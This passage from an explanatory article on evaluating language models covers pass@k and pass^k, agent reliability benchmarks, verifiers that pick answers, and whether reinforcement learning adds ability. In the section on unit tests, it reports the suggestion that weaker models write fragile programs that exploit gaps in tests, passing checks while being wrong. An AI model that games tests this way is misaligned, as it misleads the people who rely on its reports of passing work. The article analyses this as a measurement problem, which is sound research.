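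In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to translate problems into formal logic and pass them to a solver. On 7,254 problems, training raised the smallest model's pass@4 only from 97.0% to 99.8%, but raised its pass^4 from 64.1% to 91.7%. Pass@4 was high from the start because many of the problems had only a few possible answers. Four random guesses at a true-or-false question include the right answer 94% of the time, but all four are right only 6% of the time. Before training, the model solved 2,379 of the problems on one, two or three of its four attempts, and after training it solved 86.7% of these on all four.

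Estimating pass^k from n attempts with c successes works the same way as estimating pass@k. The estimate C(c, k)/C(n, k), which is the share of all sets of k attempts that contain only successes, is correct on average. The shortcut (c/n)^k is too high on average. For a problem with a success rate of 90%, pass^20 is 12%, but the shortcut gives 26% on average when n is 20.

### Allowing for some failures

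Sixteen successes in a row is a hard test even for a good solver. A model with a 90% success rate passes it only 18.5% of the time, and few teachers would say that a pupil who gets nine sums in ten right has no method. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, therefore proposed G-Pass@k, which adds a threshold τ between 0 and 1. It is the probability that at least a fraction τ of k attempts succeed:

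G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(c, j)·C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), averaged over problems,

where the sum runs over every j from τk, rounded up, to k. At τ = 1 this is pass^k, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes pass@k. With a threshold of 12 in 16, the model with a 90% success rate passes 98% of the time, and one with a 50% success rate passes 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues also average the scores over the thresholds above one half, to get a single number that they call mG-Pass@k.

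They ran each model 48 times per question on LiveMathBench, a set of problems they collected from mathematics competitions and examinations. The single-answer scores below come from greedy decoding, except those for o1-mini, which are averaged over 20 attempts.

| Model | Single answer | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-2411 | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |
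| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 41.9% | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.7% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 74.1% | 76.3% | 67.3% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B scores ten points higher than Mistral-Large on a single answer but scores lower when all 16 answers must be right. On 45 harder competition problems, o1-mini's score fell from 60.3% to 15.6%.

Liu and colleagues describe these drops as instability, which is fair for o1-mini on the harder problems. But any model whose success rates are not all 0 or 1 must score lower as the threshold rises, so the size of a drop means little without a comparison. If DeepSeek R1 had the same 81.1% success rate on every problem, it would get all 16 attempts right on only 3.5% of problems. Its actual score of 69.5% means it solved most of these problems nearly every time.

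### Agents that act on records

Reliability matters more when a failed attempt has consequences. A company can't let a program issue a customer three different refunds and then keep the correct one, the way a mathematician can throw away 15 bad proofs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and has to follow a company's rules while changing bookings or orders. The test then compares the final database with the correct one.

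GPT-4o, one of the best models in 2024, scored below 25% on pass^8 in the retail part of the test. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives its single-attempt score as 61%. An agent that succeeded 61% of the time on every task would have a pass^8 of about 2%, so GPT-4o handled some tasks dependably, though far fewer than its single-attempt score suggests.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran a similar test on newer models, with 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks in areas such as retail, car insurance and staff support. The table shows how many tasks each model solved never, sometimes and always.

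| Model | Average success | Never | Sometimes | All 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the two imaginary models that both average 50%. Their averages differ by one point, but GPT-6 Astra either succeeds every time or fails every time on three-quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 does so on a fifth. Kimi-K3 is the better choice for someone who can try repeatedly and check the results. But checking is hard on these tasks, because 81% of the failed attempts across 12 models ended normally after the agent had changed some record, and a customer could easily have mistaken them for successes.

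Some of the variation between attempts comes from outside the agents. The simulated customer can word its replies differently each time, and Li and colleagues count a technical error, such as a failed connection to the model, as a failed attempt.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted to measure consistency independently of how often an agent succeeds. They ran 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of τ-bench and of GAIA, a test that requires web searches and work with files. For each task they calculated (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate, and then averaged over tasks. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years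 of rising accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

The results of Li and colleagues give a better picture of the newest models. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but solves 231 tasks on every attempt, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4, so greater accuracy cannot explain the difference. It also fails 147 tasks on every attempt, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4, so its consistency includes failures as well as successes. Errors in the test may cause some consistent failures, because an agent that handles a task correctly will fail every time if the expected result is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

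A pass^k of zero can likewise mean either that an agent is unreliable or that it lacks the ability to do the task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of data-analysis tasks, and 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one group of tasks. One agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, solved 54% of a group of 48 tasks at least once but only 31% all three times, which is a lack of reliability. It never solved any of another 18 tasks, which may be a lack of ability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs task by task, because a new version of an agent may become reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and an average can hide these changes.

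### How many attempts are enough

Three or five attempts provide little information about the success rate on any one problem. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting a probability distribution for the success rate, p, instead of a bare score. Before any attempts, the method treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution with density proportional to p^s·(1 − p)^(n−s) and mean (s + 1)/(n + 2).

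With three successes in four attempts, the mean is 4/6, or 67%, and there is a 95% probability that p lies between 28% and 95%. With four successes in four attempts, the mean is 83% and the range is 48% to 99.5%. Under this distribution, the chance that the next eight attempts all succeed is 13% in the first case and 38% in the second, so four successes in four attempts are weak evidence that a method always succeeds.

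For a benchmark of M questions, the estimated score is the average of the means. If m is the mean for a question, the variance of the estimated score is

σ² = Σ m(1 − m) / [M²(n + 3)],

where the sum runs over the questions. To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A result of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the higher-scoring model is really better on these questions.

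Hariri and colleagues tested the method on simulated models whose true success rates they had set. Two of the models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 attempts at each question, the better one came out ahead 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 for each model. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of five points would take only about 14 attempts per question. When they compared 11 real models on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, the ranking had not reliably settled after 80 attempts at each problem.

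More attempts reduce only the uncertainty about how well a model does on the questions in the test. A different set of 30 questions could favour the other model, and repeating the first set can't show whether it would. Li and colleagues account for this by repeatedly resampling their 507 tasks. Even with 20 attempts per task, the resulting range for Claude Opus 5's average is 62.8% to 70.2%, so its one-point lead over GPT-5.4 is not meaningful.

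Hariri and colleagues also argue that their Bayesian estimate ranks models more reliably than pass@k or pass^k. This is less convincing, because they judge rankings of real models against average accuracy over 80 attempts, and with a uniform starting distribution their estimate always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Pass^k measures success on every attempt, so it can rank models differently. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra is fifth on average success but second on tasks solved every time, and more attempts would not necessarily remove that difference. The Bayesian estimate also can't separate the two models that average 50% unless the tester looks at the distribution for each problem.

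### The same mistake every time

A model that has memorised an answer from its training data will give it on every attempt, and pass^k cannot distinguish this from solving the problem. A model with a wrong method can also give the same wrong answer every time. Its pass^k is then zero, but a user without an answer key sees only that all the attempts agree.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers agree. The main comparison used two sizes of the model Qwen3, which can either write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or answer without one, with the same weights in both cases. Each model made eight attempts at every problem in five benchmarks. If n of the attempts at a problem are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

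Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

summed over the wrong answers. This is the probability that two wrong attempts, picked at random, give the same answer. If five attempts are wrong and four of them give 12, the index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

The index rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was switched on. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the index would be 0.33.

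Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors came from fewer and probably harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index still rose in all nine cases with enough problems to compare. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of the rise, since a model that reasons well would keep giving the same correct answer and be marked wrong each time.

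Agreement among attempts was still of some use, even though wrong attempts agreed more often. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which the model got fewer than half of its attempts right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but the attempts behind each wrong answer would be more likely to agree.

Althoubi also calculates how well any sign of confidence, including agreement, could possibly work on multiple-choice questions. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer shows more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for a useless sign and 100% for a perfect one. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses the others with chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Nothing in the model's output separates a lucky guess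 from an unlucky one, so lucky guesses beat wrong answers only half the time. The ceiling is therefore

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where c is 25%. The formula implies that it knew 18% of the answers and that 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Agreement among its attempts was 0.605, below the ceiling of 0.735. The calculation assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, so it doesn't cover a model that can rule out two of the four options.

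Lucky guesses can also repeat. A model that picks the second option whenever it doesn't know the answer will get the same questions right every time, about a quarter of those it guesses on, and pass^k will count them as reliable successes. Althoubi cites an audit by Ding (2026) that found some of this in practice. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%.

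## How the correct attempt is picked out

Pass@k gives a model credit for a right answer anywhere among its attempts, even if nobody could find it without the answer key. A user needs one answer, so Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits success into two factors: the chance that at least one attempt is right, and the chance that the system then chooses a right one. More attempts raise the first factor, while the second depends on the *verifier*, or whatever decides which attempt to accept.

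### Who does the choosing

The verifier may belong to the system under test or to the testers. A simple way to tell is to ask whether it would work on an unsolved problem. An answer key would not, so testers who use one to find the correct attempt credit the model with their own knowledge.

| Verifier | Which attempt it accepts | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or hidden tests | One that matches what the examiner knows | The evaluator |
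| Unit tests that come with the task | A program that gives the listed outputs | The system |
| Formal proof checker | A proof in which every step follows | The system |
| Majority vote | The most common answer | The system |
| Learned scorer | The answer with the highest score | The system |
| The model as its own judge | The answer the model prefers | The system |

Unit tests are listed twice because it matters who has them. Brown and colleagues credited DeepSeek's model with solving 56% of SWE-bench Lite after 250 attempts, using the benchmark's own tests to identify the working fixes. A programmer fixing a new bug would have to write such tests first. People can also act as verifiers, and a researcher who reads ten answers and publishes the best one deserves part of the credit.

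### How many accepted answers are right

Suppose that an attempt is right with probability p, that the verifier accepts a right answer with probability s, and that it accepts a wrong one with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

Suppose a hard problem has p = 1%, and the verifier accepts every right answer and only 2% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about one third. The verifier rarely makes a mistake, but wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones, so it accepts about two wrong answers for every right one.

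More attempts do not make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because the chance is one in three whether it came first or thousandth. For a system that picks at random among its accepted attempts, Iyengar gives the exact probability of returning a right answer after N attempts: (ps/A) × [1 − (1 − A)^N], where A = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts a given attempt. The table applies this formula to the example.

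| Attempts | At least one is right | System returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 17% | 74% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 34% | 66% | almost 0% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by s/f. In the example s/f is 50, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into roughly 1 to 2. With a model that is right half the time, the same verifier gives odds of 50 to 1. So even if nearly all the answers a verifier accepts from a good model are right, most of those it accepts from a poor model may be wrong.

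If f is zero, every accepted answer is right, and s affects only how many attempts the system needs. Formal proof checkers such as Lean come closest to this. A proof that Lean accepts is equally sound whether it took one attempt or a million, as long as the formal statement expresses the intended question.

With few attempts, rejecting right answers can do more harm than accepting wrong ones. Iyengar examined a software agent whose repairs were right 32.5% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. When a language model screened the repairs, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again.

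### Unit tests that miss errors

Unit tests check a program only on the inputs they include. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effects of this limitation in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, because both have extended versions with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and treated the extended tests' results as the truth. They collected at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

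For each model, they calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. This share is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts. It was lower for weaker models, and for many of them it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. One program that passed only the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It turned decimals into whole numbers, but the original tests contained no decimals.

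Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. At lower penalties, the best number varied widely between models, for reasons they could not identify.

More attempts can do harm because tasks differ in difficulty, and a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. In the paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the model succeeds on 87% of attempts at the easy tasks, which are 58% of the total, and on 13% of attempts at the rest. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. At these rates, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, one that first passes on the second attempt is right 58% of the time, and one that first passes on the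 third is right 42% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt already does more harm than good on average.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts reread answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. They judged 28% of these answers wrong when two attempts had been enough to produce one, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models judged the same answers. One found about half as many errors as the experts, and the other found about a quarter as many.

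Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models tend to write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests, perhaps because they understand the tasks less well. That explanation isn't necessary, since under the formula a low p is enough to make many of the accepted programs wrong. Iyengar's later measurements also suggest the opposite pattern. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly correct.

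Iyengar calls this a replication, but the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and Iyengar means the share of wrong programs that are accepted (f). Both findings can therefore be true. If a model is right 90% of the time and f is 31%, 97% of its accepted programs are right. If a model is right 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, the figure is 88%. An estimate of f from one model therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

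### Votes, scores and judges

Without an answer key or tests, the simplest method is a *majority vote*, which picks the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for written-out reasoning as self-consistency. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 attempts raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The right answer can win without a majority. For example, if it appears in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, it wins almost any large vote.

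The vote selects the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose 40% of attempts give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong one. A vote of three is then right 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2% of the time, although the right answer is almost certainly among the 101.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the resulting gap on published collections of attempts. The table also includes Iyengar's figure for the vote on MATH.

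| Model and test | Attempts per problem | Average single attempt | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 10,000 | 27% | 43% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On MATH-500, voting reached a score of 45% after about 64 attempts and then barely changed. More than half of that score came from problems the model usually got wrong, but with such varied wrong answers that the correct one was still the most common. A lucky answer that turns up once in 300 attempts almost never wins the vote, so a high voting score is better evidence than high coverage that the model has a method, although a memorised answer would also win.

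In *best-of-N*, a second model, trained to predict whether answers are right, scores N attempts, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This can find a right answer that is not the most common one, but more attempts also make it more likely that the system will find a wrong answer the scorer overrates. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, and the scorer rates it above every right answer. The mistake hardly affects the scorer's average accuracy, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including that answer, which the system would then return.

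Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Best-of-Majority*. If the scorer's mean squared error is ε², there are cases in which the chance of returning a wrong answer grows in proportion to ε√N once N exceeds 1/p. They also proved that majority voting can fail no matter how many attempts are sampled. They propose discarding rare answers and then choosing the highest-scoring answer among the rest, which removes the danger of sampling too much.

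These are worst cases, and how well a scorer does in practice depends on the subject. Iyengar reports that Weaver, a system that combines many scorers and judges, picked a right answer for 86–93% of MATH-500 problems. On GPQA's science questions it did so for about 43%, which was worse than asking one language model once whether to accept each answer.

A model can also judge its own attempts. In *universal self-consistency*, it reads all of them and picks one, which extends voting to essays and other answers that don't match word for word. *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (2024) uses this method as a baseline.

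Language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second judge helps less than it seems to. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of eight such judges. Replacing one judgment with the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio of these rates, s/f, fell slightly from 1.84 to 1.79, so the extra judging made an accepted answer a little less trustworthy. On GPQA the same change helped, adding 4.8 percentage points when the model made 64 attempts.

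### From a million programs to a thousand samples

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's AlphaCode, the best-known early system built on selection. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each contest problem and ran them on the one or two examples in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. A separate model then generated more test inputs. AlphaCode grouped the surviving programs by their outputs on these inputs and submitted one from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all. The grouping works like a majority vote because correct programs produce the same outputs, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

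Up to that point, AlphaCode used only information available to human contestants. The contest's hidden tests then determined whether any of its ten submissions was right, though human contestants can also resubmit, at a penalty. Across ten contests in December 2021, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. When its developers submitted ten programs at random, without filtering, generating more samples did not raise the share of problems solved.

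They also checked by hand whether solutions that passed benchmark tests were correct. About 30% were wrong on HumanEval, 60% on APPS, and 62% on their own contest data. They cut the last figure to 4% by raising the number of tests per problem from about 12 to 204 and dropping problems with poor tests. Better tests, if funded, can thus remove most of the problem that Stroebl and colleagues describe.

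Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode with a stronger language model and a learned scorer that picked the best program in each group. It solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. It needed only about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode's score with a million, so it relied far less on selection to reach that score.

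A year later, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 attempted the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with two different sample budgets. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results on 100 non-public tasks. With 6 samples per task, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 a task. With 1,024 samples per task, it scored the 87.5% mentioned in the first section, at about $4,560 a task. These costs are later estimates based on the price of o3-pro, a different model. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to do the same task.

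ARC Prize did not report how OpenAI turned 1,024 samples into an answer, and could only guess that an evaluating model guided the search. It is therefore unclear how much of the extra 12 points came from the model rather than the selector. But the model achieved most of its score with only six samples, and six random guesses at a whole grid would score almost nothing. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC AGI*, that version at its medium setting scored well above the level of about 30% where models that follow a single line of reasoning tend to plateau, but below the earlier version's 75.7%.

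These scores are now out of date. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and above 90% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive environments whose rules the solver has to discover. Its scoring counts the solver's actions, so trial and error lowers the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that brute-force methods still need far more actions than people do, but that leading models generally need about as many as a person once they have worked out the rules.

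### Comparing scores fairly

Two systems being compared should have the same budget, and the one that looks weaker should have sensible settings. Labiad and colleagues rechecked a published method that gives a model hints before it answers. The method had reportedly beaten plain repeated sampling, but the original comparison had restricted the plain attempts to the most likely words, which made them too similar. With looser settings and 100 attempts for each method, plain sampling did better for 24 of 25 pairs of models.

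Models given the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computing. Iyengar estimates that one attempt at a MATH problem by Llama-3-70B uses as much computing as about eight by Llama-3-8B. Calls to a judge require additional computing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accounts for these differences by plotting each score against its cost per task.

A report should also name the selector, and the tests used to choose an attempt should not be used to grade it. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have seen no errors if they had used HumanEval's original tests for both.

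A report should give the single-attempt score beside the selected one, and coverage as well where testers have it. Llama-3.2-1B scores 27% on MATH-500 with a single attempt and 45% with voting, and its coverage is 88%. Voting therefore adds 18 points without any outside help. The remaining 43 points are problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts but whose correct answers the vote could not pick out. Reporting only the 88% would credit the model with all of them.

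## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or makes existing solutions likelier

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is also selection over trials, but its result stays in the model. Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from RLVR.

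Training starts from a base model and a large set of problems with known answers or unit tests. In each round the model makes, say, eight attempts at a problem. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, then scores each attempt against its group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

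If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the words in positive-scoring attempts more probable and the words in negative-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted model then generates the next round of attempts. An attempt that reached the right number by luck gets the same score as one that reached it by sound reasoning.

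If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 92% of the time when the success rate p is 1%, and 99% of the time when it is 0.1%. Rewarding the whole group for containing at least one success doesn't help. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, shows that this only multiplies the ordinary adjustment by k(1 − p)^(k−1), so an adjustment of zero stays zero.

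In theory, training of this kind cannot create a solution from nothing. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives a formula for the ideal outcome, which in its simplest case is

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/λ) · p/(1 − p),

where p and q are the success rates before and after training and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the factor e^(1/λ) is 100, a success rate of 1% becomes 50%, one in a million becomes one in 10,000, and zero stays zero. Real training is less tidy. A change to the weights that helps with one problem also alters the model's behaviour on others, so the model may improve on a problem that it never solved during training, or get worse on one that it used to solve. It takes experiments to find out whether a trained model solves problems that its base model could not reach with many attempts.

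### The curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They measured pass@k before and after training, with k up to 1,024 on some tests. The table lists the starting models, whose names include their size in billions of weights.

| Subject | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
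| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B); Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, the 32B base model's score was about nine percentage points higher than the trained model's when each had 128 attempts per problem. One trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points with one attempt but still fell behind with more. The results for programming and images followed the same pattern. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least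 once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Both can happen because, after training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model did. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

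Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every k they tested. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

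According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the results unsurprising but objected to the narrow training data. The models he criticized had trained only on GSM8K and MATH, which he called "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training." Yue agreed that OpenAI's models probably get other kinds of training that the study left out.

### Lucky answers at large k

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, so a base model that catches up with the trained model at that point may just be guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems on which a model succeeded less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved. They checked only six AIME problems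 and found a valid solution for five.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) A smaller language model judged each piece of reasoning several times. The researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the judgments to be favourable.

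They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. On pass@k, the base model's score caught up with the trained model's as k increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model scored clearly higher on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could already reach most answers by reasoning, and not at all on Minerva.

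These results depend on a small model's judgment of long mathematical arguments, and that model may have rejected sound reasoning because the base model wrote it untidily. Wen and colleagues read examples where the base model sometimes reached the right answer but the small model accepted none of its reasoning, and they agreed that the errors were serious. Untidy writing is unlikely to explain the whole AIME gap.

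Lucky guesses are hardly possible when the answer is a program, but studies of programming tests still disagree. Yue and colleagues found that the original model overtook the trained one when both were given enough attempts. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept its lead over the model it was trained from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, at up to 1,024 attempts. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also kept a lead, which came entirely from the medium and hard problems. Guessing therefore cannot be the only reason that studies disagree, and the details of the training must also matter.

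### Longer training and other kinds of task

Lambert's objection is a reason to train for longer on more varied problems, as NVIDIA researchers did in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, summarises the outcome as a lasting expansion of ability on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike the training data, with plateaus on others. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the model stopped improving or began to get worse.

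In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for information. Some questions need several searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who the director is, and repeating one-search attempts cannot replace the second search. They therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. For each T, they estimated this probability in the same way as pass@k.

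They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 search questions and tested it with up to 64 attempts and five rounds. A third model learned by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 questions. Each row of the table covers 100 test problems.

| Task | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
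| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the sequential questions, the base model scored slightly higher with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

The numbers are too small for such a firm conclusion. In mathematics, three problems were gained and three lost after training, so changes of that size can occur without any overall effect. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence of a real gain. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with imitation,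 where the agent trained by reinforcement solved nine sequential questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved.

Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of attempts, but 64 failed attempts cannot show that the base model would never succeed. They also found that training mostly shifted probability among search strategies the base model already used. The agent improved mainly in how it used the information it found.

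### Which problems training loses

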